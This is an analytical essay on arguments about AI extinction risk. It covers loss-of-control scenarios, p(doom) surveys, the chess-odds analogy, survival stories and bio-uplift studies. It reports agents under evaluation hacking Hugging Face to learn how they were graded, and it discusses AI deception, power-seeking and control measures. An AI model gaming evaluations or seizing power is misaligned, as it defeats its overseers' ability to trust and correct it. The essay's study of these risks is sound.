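The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, says he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how AI would kill every human. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that this explanation is needed even if we assume that machines are superintelligent, want to take over and can't be unplugged. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt, but finds its account of the extinction itself weak and unconvincing.

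This is a fair challenge to arguments that stop at loss of control, as Carlsmith's does, but it is less fair to the debate as a whole. RAND's scenario of industrial warming gases, for example, is quite specific. People who give warnings also have reasons for leaving out details, or for not having any. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether anything like the published scenarios is likely, and more detail would not settle that.

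### What the research takes for granted

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for hidden assumptions in the academic literature on AI and existential risk. In September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 publications. After removing duplicates and reading the abstracts, they kept 110. At least two of the three researchers read each of these, and they dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria, which left 81.

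Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers describe dangerous AI as conscious, self-aware or sentient, often without explaining how a machine could become so. Many also begin with AI in general and move on to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's, without defining it clearly. They often cite games and benchmarks as evidence of general ability. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment and politics on which AI depends. One exception is the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that progress will run into physical limits and that research is becoming less productive. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the scenarios are closer to "wishful worries", a phrase they borrow for problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible futures that policymakers should put first.

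The review gives few counts, so it is hard to tell whether "a considerable proportion" means 20 papers or 50. It also excludes blogs, books and commentaries, where Bareis and colleagues say most of the discussion takes place. They note that critics seem to publish outside the reviewed literature too. They did their search before *Gradual Disempowerment* was published, and that paper is almost entirely about the economic and political conditions they found missing. Carlsmith's argument also does not require a conscious machine.

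An unexamined assumption may still be true. The most important assumption behind worries about loss of control is that someone can build a superintelligence. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build one. He thinks nobody knows how to do it, or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. AI companies hope their models will design better successors, but he dismisses this as an idea futurists have been promoting since the 1960s.

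The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related objection, that it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising, because any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no good reason why it would do so just below human ability. When the two men debated in 2022 whether larger models would stop failing at problems such as adding one trophy to two, Pinker doubted it. The next generation of models could do such sums easily, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

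This history is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI will never do, including Newport's. But it is much weaker evidence about whether a more capable AI would try to harm people or could kill all of them.

### Who benefits from the fear

After Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning, many people saw his post as either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios. More broadly, the science writer Philip Ball complains in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists hardly asked where the claims came from, because they assumed that the people who make AI must know best. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and presenting its leaders as geniuses, so that saying AI is dangerous becomes a way of boasting about it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*,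 similarly objects to technology leaders who claim that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it.

Marcus thinks the fear also brings in money, because investors add billions each time someone warns that AI will kill everyone. But he doesn't think the fear is fake. He treats Coxon's post as useful evidence of what people inside the companies believe, though not that they are right. Ball suspects the industry has come to believe its own myth.

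In an earlier essay, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport blames ideology more than profit. He traces the danger to a narrow type of AI agent, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and then carries it out. Such agents are mostly harmless, but they become dangerous when developers give them hacking tools, remove the model's safeguards, place few limits on what they can do and leave them running for days without supervision. Newport thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could abandon this work at almost no cost to their expected revenue. He guesses they continue because they believe it will lead to a superintelligence that saves or destroys the world.

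If Newport is right, companies can solve the problem simply by no longer building such agents, and keep the products people like. But the two may be hard to separate, because customers want agents that can finish long jobs without help, which requires some of the same persistence and independence. Removing hacking tools and adding supervision would be easier than giving up long-running agents.

Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and said that executives express more fear in private than in the press. Marks, his former colleague, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. These are reasons to think that the fear is sincere, though sincere people can be wrong. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that industry leaders may have selfish reasons for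 wanting to slow AI down, but warn that ignoring the danger could be catastrophic.

A speaker's motives matter more when readers can't check the claim for themselves. Anyone can check RAND's reasoning about warming gases, but Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement by someone who works for an AI company, so it is reasonable to ask what influenced it. The same question applies to people who offer reassurance. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that one of the best-known sceptical essays is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it would not make the essay wrong.

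Critics also argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Bareis and colleagues argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so time spent on a hypothetical disaster leaves less for problems such as the power of large technology companies or the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in a 2025 study with three survey experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic AI made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. The study did not examine how governments divide their time and money, where the competition for attention may be stronger.

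### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an alternative picture of the future in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control and that will transform society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

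They separate the invention of new AI methods from turning them into products and from the time people take to adopt them. Even if invention became very fast, the later stages would depend on human habits, laws and costly trial and error. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station to raise productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

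Narayanan and Kapoor think this slow process would also filter out dangerous systems, because organisations give a machine important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory, and so before it could turn the world into paperclips. They regard deception, in which a system behaves well until it gains power, as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix, partly with the help of other AI. They also propose ordinary safety measures, such as monitoring, automatic shutdowns and strict limits on what each system can access. Their analysis excludes military AI, so it offers little reassurance about automated war.

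Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help people find out. They think it is like the asteroid YR4, which astronomers estimated in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because it depends mostly on events that have not happened yet.

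The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* against treating speculative risks as a separate category and giving them lower priority. It also disputes the claims that AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI without aligning it.

The distinction helps researchers decide what to study, but it does not reduce the risk for someone who has to act now. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the assumptions behind catastrophic misalignment are correct, and a 25% chance of extinction if they are. The overall risk is then 5%, even though later research might show that it was always zero. Astronomers took the asteroid YR4 seriously even though it might miss. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty. They disagree with their critics mostly about what to do in the meantime, because they think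 drastic measures against superintelligence would do great harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

An incident in 2026 exposed a gap in the argument, because slow adoption offers no protection against harm that AI agents cause during testing, before any customer has decided whether to trust them. While OpenAI was evaluating some of its agents, hundreds of them gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

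Kapoor and Narayanan still think much of their framework has held up. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from able to do serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The public reaction was fierce, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit AI safety advocates with keeping up the pressure on companies. They are cautiously optimistic that methods of control can keep pace with AI, provided companies invest in them.

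Early failures are better than a first failure that nobody survives, but people only learn about the agents they catch. Clumsy agents are the easiest to catch, so these incidents can't show whether people would notice a more skilful one in time. Christiano had long expected fairly gradual progress and thought AI would be made safe, but he has become more worried. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

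### What the odds are worth

Individual estimates of p(doom) cover almost the whole range. Among those Axios collected, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.99% and Elon Musk about 20%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton gives 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Ball reports that Hinton still called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight. The Spectator (2025) describes p(doom) as a pseudo-scientific way to express how strongly someone believes in the danger.

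Researchers have tried to improve on individual guesses by asking many people the same carefully worded questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that brought together experts on existential risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. From June to October 2022, the 169 participants made forecasts, worked in teams and tried to change one another's minds.

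The largest survey of AI researchers followed in autumn 2023, and AI Impacts published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Its 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI venues, and about 15% of the people invited took part. Different groups saw different versions of the question about extinction.

| What people estimated | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |
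| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
| AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | AI researchers, 2023 | 10% |

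Only the tournament asked about extinction separately, and it counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. Dividing its median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely participants thought an AI catastrophe was to end in extinction, about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. Those figures are high if RAND is right about how hard it would be to reach the last survivors.

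The survey's last two answers are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet the median for loss of control alone was twice as high. Most likely, the wording brought a particular danger to mind. If a few words can double the answer, the survey shows that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but it doesn't measure how great the danger is.

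The superforecasters earned their good record on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, so it does not settle the matter either. In the tournament, their median forecast was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts' was 2030. It happened in 2025. This weakens any low estimate of extinction risk that relied on AI improving slowly, but someone who is good at predicting mathematics scores may be no better at predicting extinction.

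Discussion has done little to narrow the disagreement. In a follow-up that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks examining one another's arguments. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Their medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%, for a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful enough to cause such harm.

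The deeper objection to all these figures is that they have no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to calculate a frequency. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting fires in similar houses, but no one has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to count. Forecasters have to choose something else to compare it to, and that choice can determine their estimate.

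The rule of succession shows how much an estimate based on past cases depends on which cases are counted. If something has not happened in n earlier cases, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) in the next one. If AI is the latest of about 1,000 major inventions, none of which has ended humanity, the chance that AI will do so is about 0.1%. But if AI is the first invention that could design its own successors, there are no earlier cases, and the rule gives 50%. Neither answer is credible, and the evidence about AI is the same in both. The count of past inventions is also biased, because nobody would be left to record one that had killed everyone.

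Bareis and colleagues add that numbers make a guess look objective and make the person who offers it look like an expert. This is a good argument against treating 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. There is no useful record of past nuclear wars between superpowers either, and governments still have to decide how much to spend on preventing one. A government that does nothing about AI is also judging the odds, even if it never states a figure.

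Rough estimates can still help when a decision would be the same across the whole range. A precaution that required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the risk of extinction would be worth taking whether that risk was 0.4% or 10%. Stopping AI development altogether would require far more sacrifice, so the case for it depends more on which figure is closer to the truth.

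## Whether a warning needs a specific mechanism

Others besides Marcus ask how AI would kill everyone. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists reasons people give for not worrying, and one of its categories is "How-skeptics". These sceptics want a mechanism, meaning an account of the steps that would lead to the disaster. Many people who warn about AI reply that a danger can be real even if nobody can describe it in advance.

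*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites two standard definitions of risk from safety engineering, which differ on whether risk includes a scenario. Kaplan and Garrick defined risk in 1981 as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences, so a warning without a scenario would be incomplete. An international standard defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, without mentioning a scenario, but an estimate of that probability still needs some basis.

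### Nielsen's three paradoxes

Nielsen thinks there are three reasons why it is so hard to argue convincingly about extinction, and he calls them persuasion paradoxes.

A convincing recipe for causing extinction is itself dangerous. Working instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would prove the danger far better than speculation that an AI might discover some, but publishing them would create the danger. Even showing that one step is easier than people thought could help an attacker. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for true information that could help someone do harm. Nielsen once heard an investor complain that people who fear AI never explain in detail how things will go wrong. Nielsen sympathised, but he considers the vagueness "something to celebrate and preserve".

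The risk of helping an attacker justifies vagueness about weapons, but it is a poor reason to be vague about other pathways. Explaining how people might lose their wages and political power, or why training might produce an AI that seeks power, would not help anyone commit murder. Even for physical threats, RAND discussed warming gases in general terms without publishing instructions. Someone with no scenario at all could also claim to be withholding the details for safety, and readers would have no way to tell.

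The second paradox is that a convincing warning changes what people do. If someone had shown around 1940 that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. A successful warning can therefore look like a false alarm afterwards. This weakens the argument that AI is probably safe because earlier predictions of doom did not come true. The hole in the ozone layer, for example, became less of a threat largely because governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol. They could do so because scientists had identified the chemicals responsible, so this example is also a reason to want a mechanism.

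Nielsen's third paradox is that if a human can describe a path to extinction in detail, that path does not require superhuman intelligence. The RAND team's most dangerous scenario, for example, needed nothing that only an AI could do. But Nielsen slightly overstates the point, because humans can describe plans that no human could carry out, such as having an AI do ten years of research in a month or hold a million persuasive conversations at once.

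People know some limits on a superintelligence, such as the laws of physics, but they are worse at judging what is possible within those limits. Nielsen wrote that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have worked out how to make nuclear weapons by thought alone, because it would have needed many experiments. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the Sun alone was enough to suggest that huge explosions were possible, since nobody at the time could explain what powered it.

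Describing a route also gives people a chance to block it. Governments could restrict the warming gases, but that would not protect against routes nobody had thought of. Having a defence against every known scenario would be reassuring only if those scenarios made up most of the possible ones. Some defences work against unknown routes because they stop a step that many routes share. For example, limiting the machines an AI can control is useful even if nobody knows what the AI would do with them.

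Nielsen stresses that the paradoxes would apply even if the fear of AI were nonsense. They also make it harder to argue against the danger. If nobody could describe how a natural pandemic might kill everyone, that would be a reasonable argument against the threat. The lack of a description is a weaker argument when people have good reasons to keep the details quiet. The paradoxes explain why some evidence of the danger is missing, but they aren't evidence of it themselves.

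### The chess analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can predict the result without knowing the steps. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website, they compare a superintelligence to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. They could not predict its moves without being at least as good at chess, but they could easily predict that it would beat them.

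That prediction is reliable because chess has fixed rules, a goal that both players know, and an enormous record of past results, which Elo ratings summarise. A player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimates their rating at about 1100 and gives Stockfish 14's as 3549. Under the formula, titotal's expected score is about one in 1.3 million.

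There is no record of conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence, so the chess analogy can't justify as much confidence as a record of chess games does. It also assumes that the AI would oppose people, which Boudry and other critics dispute. And a chess player can win with most of the opponent's pieces still on the board, so the analogy supports at most the claim that people would lose control, and extinction would need a further argument.

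titotal tested another assumption, that greater intelligence makes up for any lack of resources. They played Stockfish after removing some of its pieces, and tried to swap off the remaining ones until their own extra material decided the game. This worked easily when Stockfish had no queen, but not when it was missing only a rook or a knight. titotal concluded that humanity might defeat a more intelligent AI if people discovered it early, while they still had far more resources.

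Later results make this less reassuring. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, another chess program, tuned versions of it to play with missing pieces. McShane (2025) reports in *Man and machine* that one version started without a knight and still beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, by 14 games to 2. Kaufman reports two more matches in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, in which Leela played without a rook or a queen.

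| Pieces the computer lacked | titotal against Stockfish | Nakamura against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | Won about 90% of games | Drew the match |
| Two bishops | Won about 50% | No match reported |
| Rook | Won about 2% | Lost 9.5 to 4.5 |
| Knight | Lost every game | Lost 14 to 2 |

Nakamura's matches were very fast, which favours a computer. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* also attributes the difference between the programs to what they expect from opponents. Stockfish expects perfect replies, so it gives up most of its attacking chances when far behind, whereas Leela's special versions expect human mistakes. In fast games, people now need to be close to the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even against Leela without its queen, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). An amateur like titotal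 would probably lose.

These matches still support titotal's point that a stronger player can lose if the handicap is large enough. But they also show that people can badly misjudge how much a handicap helps, since even Nakamura expected the missing rook to help him more than it did. Some positions are also impossible to win however well someone plays. McShane describes a game in which Stockfish's evaluation showed an almost certain win, but Leela gave up its queen to build a "fortress", a defensive position with no way in, and the game was drawn after 132 moves.

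Titotal accepts that, outside chess, secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. But humanity's advantage could be much greater than an extra queen if the AI depended on people for electricity and computers. An AI would also have only one real attempt, whereas chess programmers can replay the same starting position as often as they like.

### Longer stories and more routes

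Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.7^5, or about 17%. With ten such steps it would be less than 3%. So the more detail a critic asks for, the less likely the scenario is to come true exactly as described.

This calculation can also make almost anything look improbable. Splitting a 70% step in two should not change the overall probability, because the two new steps could be about 84% each. But someone who gives every step on a long list a moderate figure like 70% will get a low result whatever the subject, and that result will depend mostly on how many steps they divided the story into.

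Many unlikely routes to extinction can add up to a serious risk, so showing that each one is improbable isn't enough to dismiss the danger. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%.

However, the routes are unlikely to be independent. Many depend on the same premise, for example that someone will build a superintelligence that seeks power. If that premise is false, all of those routes fail. The table shows the effect for ten routes that each have a 1% chance overall, assuming that they are independent if the premise is true.

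| Chance that the shared premise is true | Chance of each route if it is true | Chance of at least one route |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.5% |
| 2% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

The total can't exceed the chance that the premise is true. In the last row, ten routes are no more dangerous than one. An eleventh route should do little to persuade someone who doubts the premise, but good evidence for the premise would make every route more likely.

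Misuse, an uncontrolled AI and gradual economic decline depend on partly different premises, so considering all three adds more to the total estimated risk than listing more ways for an AI to seize power. But most versions of these scenarios assume that AI will become far more capable than it is now, and all of them could fall short of extinction because some people might survive in remote places.

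### Who has to prove what

If nobody can describe the mechanism or calculate the odds, the debate depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. Emergency wards accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so dangerous. Criminal courts demand more from the prosecution than from the defence because punishing an innocent person is so bad. Similarly, Price thinks that people who dismiss the risk of extinction need a much stronger case than people who raise it.

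Few sceptics have tried to make such a case at length. The criticism often appears in the media, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds hardly any scholarly work that develops it systematically. Nielsen looked for a book-length argument that superintelligence poses only ordinary risks, and was surprised not to find one.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned against launching in freezing weather, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The example supports Price's point about listening to experts, but these experts had identified a specific mechanism. They knew which rubber seals might fail and the temperature that made failure likely, so NASA could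 have avoided the disaster by waiting for warmer weather. A general warning that the shuttle was dangerous would have given managers no reason to choose one day over another.

Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. Airlines can measure their rate because there are about 100,000 flights a day. No one could show that the risk from a new kind of AI was that low, so the limit, applied strictly, would forbid almost any technology that someone credibly linked to extinction.

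Price considers a related objection called Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger threatens to kill a trillion people unless a passer-by hands over some money. Even if the chance that the threat is real is only one in a billion, the expected number of deaths is 1,000, so the passer-by apparently ought to pay. Price replies that experts' estimates for AI are far higher than one in a billion, but this reply depends on how reliable those estimates are. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine giving an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. They think readers would want to see evidence before believing it, and that AI forecasts deserve the same treatment.

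Some arguments rely on very little evidence. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* offers an "ultra-minimal argument" that starts from the claim that superintelligence is only a matter of time. A critic replying under *The basic argument for AI safety* points out that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance that it arrives in any particular decade is small. That estimate would be a sensible starting point if people knew nothing about the subject, but it ignores how fast AI has improved this decade.

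The precautionary principle, a legal version of the case for acting early, is that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious and irreversible harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI. They acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about the principle's exact content. Even if states have this duty, they have to decide which rules would reduce the danger, which is difficult without some idea of what might go wrong.

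Arguments about expected lives saved have a similar problem. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This is a strong reason to do work that would achieve this, but we would still need to know which work that is, and a badly chosen project might achieve nothing or make things worse.

Another objection is that an argument with no mechanism cannot be refuted. titotal suggested that people could bomb the servers of an AI they caught early. One reader replied that no superintelligence would let people find out about the conflict before it had guaranteed victory. On this view, every proposed defence must fail because a sufficiently clever AI would have thought of it. titotal points out that the same reasoning would imply that the chess engine Stockfish always wins without its queen, which turned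 out to be false.

The objection is strong against someone who treats intelligence as unlimited power, but weaker against an argument like Carlsmith's, which has premises that people can dispute one at a time even though it gives no detailed plan of attack.

### Asking how humanity survives

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the usual question round. Instead of asking how AI would destroy humanity, they ask by what route humanity would survive. They explicitly leave out the exact means of destruction, and describe four survival stories:

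1. scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful;
2. humanity bans the research that would make it so;
3. extremely powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity;
4. people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They think each story has serious problems. Huge amounts of money and talent are going into making AI more capable. A ban would have to cover the whole world and last for thousands of years, and every country would be tempted to break it. AI systems may compete with people for resources and resist control. Oversight might work most of the time but fail during one of the periods when new abilities get ahead of safety methods.

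As with Nielsen's four hopes, any one story would be enough for survival, so the chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure. If each story has a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in 10,000. Cappelen and colleagues think 90% for each story is unreasonably optimistic and that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives an 80% chance to the first two stories combined would need to be at least 75% confident that at least one of the other two would come true to put the risk below 5%.

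These estimates cover more than extinction, over a few thousand years. "Destroyed" also includes a drastic fall in population and people losing meaningful choice over their own lives. A reader could accept the 5% figure and still think extinction is much less likely, especially this century.

The result also depends on how the four stories are related. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to manage, and each story has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Each story then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all four fail is about 33%, instead of the 6.25% it would be if the stories were independent. One failure suggests that AI is hard to manage, which makes the next failure more likely. The method allows for this if people estimate each story's chance assuming the earlier ones have failed, but it is easy to forget to do this. Grossi (2025)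 argues in *What are the odds?* that, because of these relationships, someone with no reason to favour any outcome should arrive at a higher risk than they might at first expect.

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, agrees that neither side should treat its own view as the default, but warns that the risk can also be overestimated. If a list of survival stories leaves out a way humanity could survive, such as many misaligned superintelligences keeping one another in check, the calculated risk will be too high. If a list of ways AI could destroy humanity is incomplete, the calculated risk will be too low. Dung therefore suggests using survival stories to find an upper bound on the risk and destruction stories to find a lower bound.

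An example from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows how such bounds work. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Whatever the other three sides show, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. The bounds on AI risk are less secure, because each known story's probability is also a guess. Dung's method can still expose some mistakes, since a lower bound above the upper bound would show that at least one of them was wrong. But this check works only if both bounds measure the same outcome, and Carlsmith's estimate covers any permanent loss of human power, while Cappelen and colleagues leave out cases where AI rules but people remain free in their personal lives.

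In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to working out whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but the friend probably won't stay away for a completely different reason. The comparison is less convincing for AI, because we know from experience why people miss parties, but have no such experience of how humanity might survive a superintelligence.

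In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) doubts that the precautionary principle would lead anyone to ban dangerous AI. Each new system may add so little risk that it seems reasonable to go ahead, even though the total risk becomes unacceptable. If each release carried a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, 500 releases would carry a chance of about 5%. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge one release or all of them together. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem, but they argue that an ideal decision-maker would take into account that each step makes later ones harder to avoid, and would at some point impose a ban.

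Replying in *Defending Alignment*, Svarc also asks for a mechanism, arguing that conflict between AI and people would not necessarily end in destruction. Nation-states pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and often come into conflict, but nobody would conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. Before drawing that conclusion, Svarc would expect "some kind of concrete mechanism", such as nuclear weapons and something about the psychology of the people in charge of them. Svarc distinguishes wanting some power from wanting ever more of it. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always seek more.

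Cappelen and colleagues answer that states keep the peace partly because they can hurt one another, whereas people may be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. They add that over thousands of years, states too could well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. They say they meant to show only that alignment is less certain than the strongest optimists believe, not that it will fail. They then divide the danger into three questions: whether an AI will seek power and self-preservation, whether people will treat it very badly, and whether catastrophe will follow if both happen. This is closer to the mechanism Svarc asked for, but it doesn't explain how the AI would destroy anyone.

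## How much AI helps people build mass-casualty weapons

People who worry most about misuse expect AI to give many more people the ability to kill on a vast scale. Researchers can partly test this by watching what volunteers achieve with existing models. They look for uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from AI.

An uplift study gives two groups the same task. One group can use AI, while the other has only ordinary sources such as search engines and textbooks. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether an alarming answer from a chatbot gave people anything they couldn't have found elsewhere. To measure success, some studies score written plans or exam answers. Others ask people to do real laboratory work with harmless materials, since it would be unethical to ask volunteers to make a weapon.

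Nearly all of this research is about biology, the field that worries Amodei most.

### Plans and exam questions

The earliest studies asked people to plan an attack on paper. In one that RAND published in 2024, 36 people with different levels of expertise did so with or without a language model. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with another, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance. The models also refused some requests, so the study partly measured their safeguards. OpenAI ran a trial the same year with 50 experts and 50 students. Some of them could use a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards, while the rest had only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

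Anthropic's 2025 trials produced stronger results, with people using its models doing notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that this was one reason the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also point out that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

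Later models have helped more. According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's results, people using Claude Mythos Preview in a spring 2026 virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Opus 4.6. But a single critical mistake could ruin a real attempt, and graders judged none of the participants' plans fully workable.

AI looks most impressive on tests of expert knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about virus research, each of which requires picking out every correct statement from a list. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). The biosecurity organisation SecureBio published the latest results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI's newest flagship scored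 about 61%, against 21.6% for experts. It scored only about three percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did worse on two other biology tests.

The experts worked alone, with 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their score probably understates what a team in a working laboratory could do. SecureBio also left out questions that the model refused to answer, so the 61% measures the model's knowledge rather than how much help the public can get from it.

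Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices can make use of an AI model's knowledge of biology. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to 17% with it. The paper's figure of a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy probably compares odds. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. But the models often did even better on their own, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to use them effectively.

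All the test problems were on a computer. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), who spent about 15 years working in or near biodefence, examines how far such tests are from estimating real-world risk. A high score could mean that a model would be a dangerous assistant, or only that it is good at answering written questions.

### Novices in the laboratory

The first laboratory trials were very small. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory attempted a routine task with common bacteria, some with a reasoning model and some with only the internet. None had done this kind of work before. The AI users did somewhat better, but with so few people the difference could easily have been luck.

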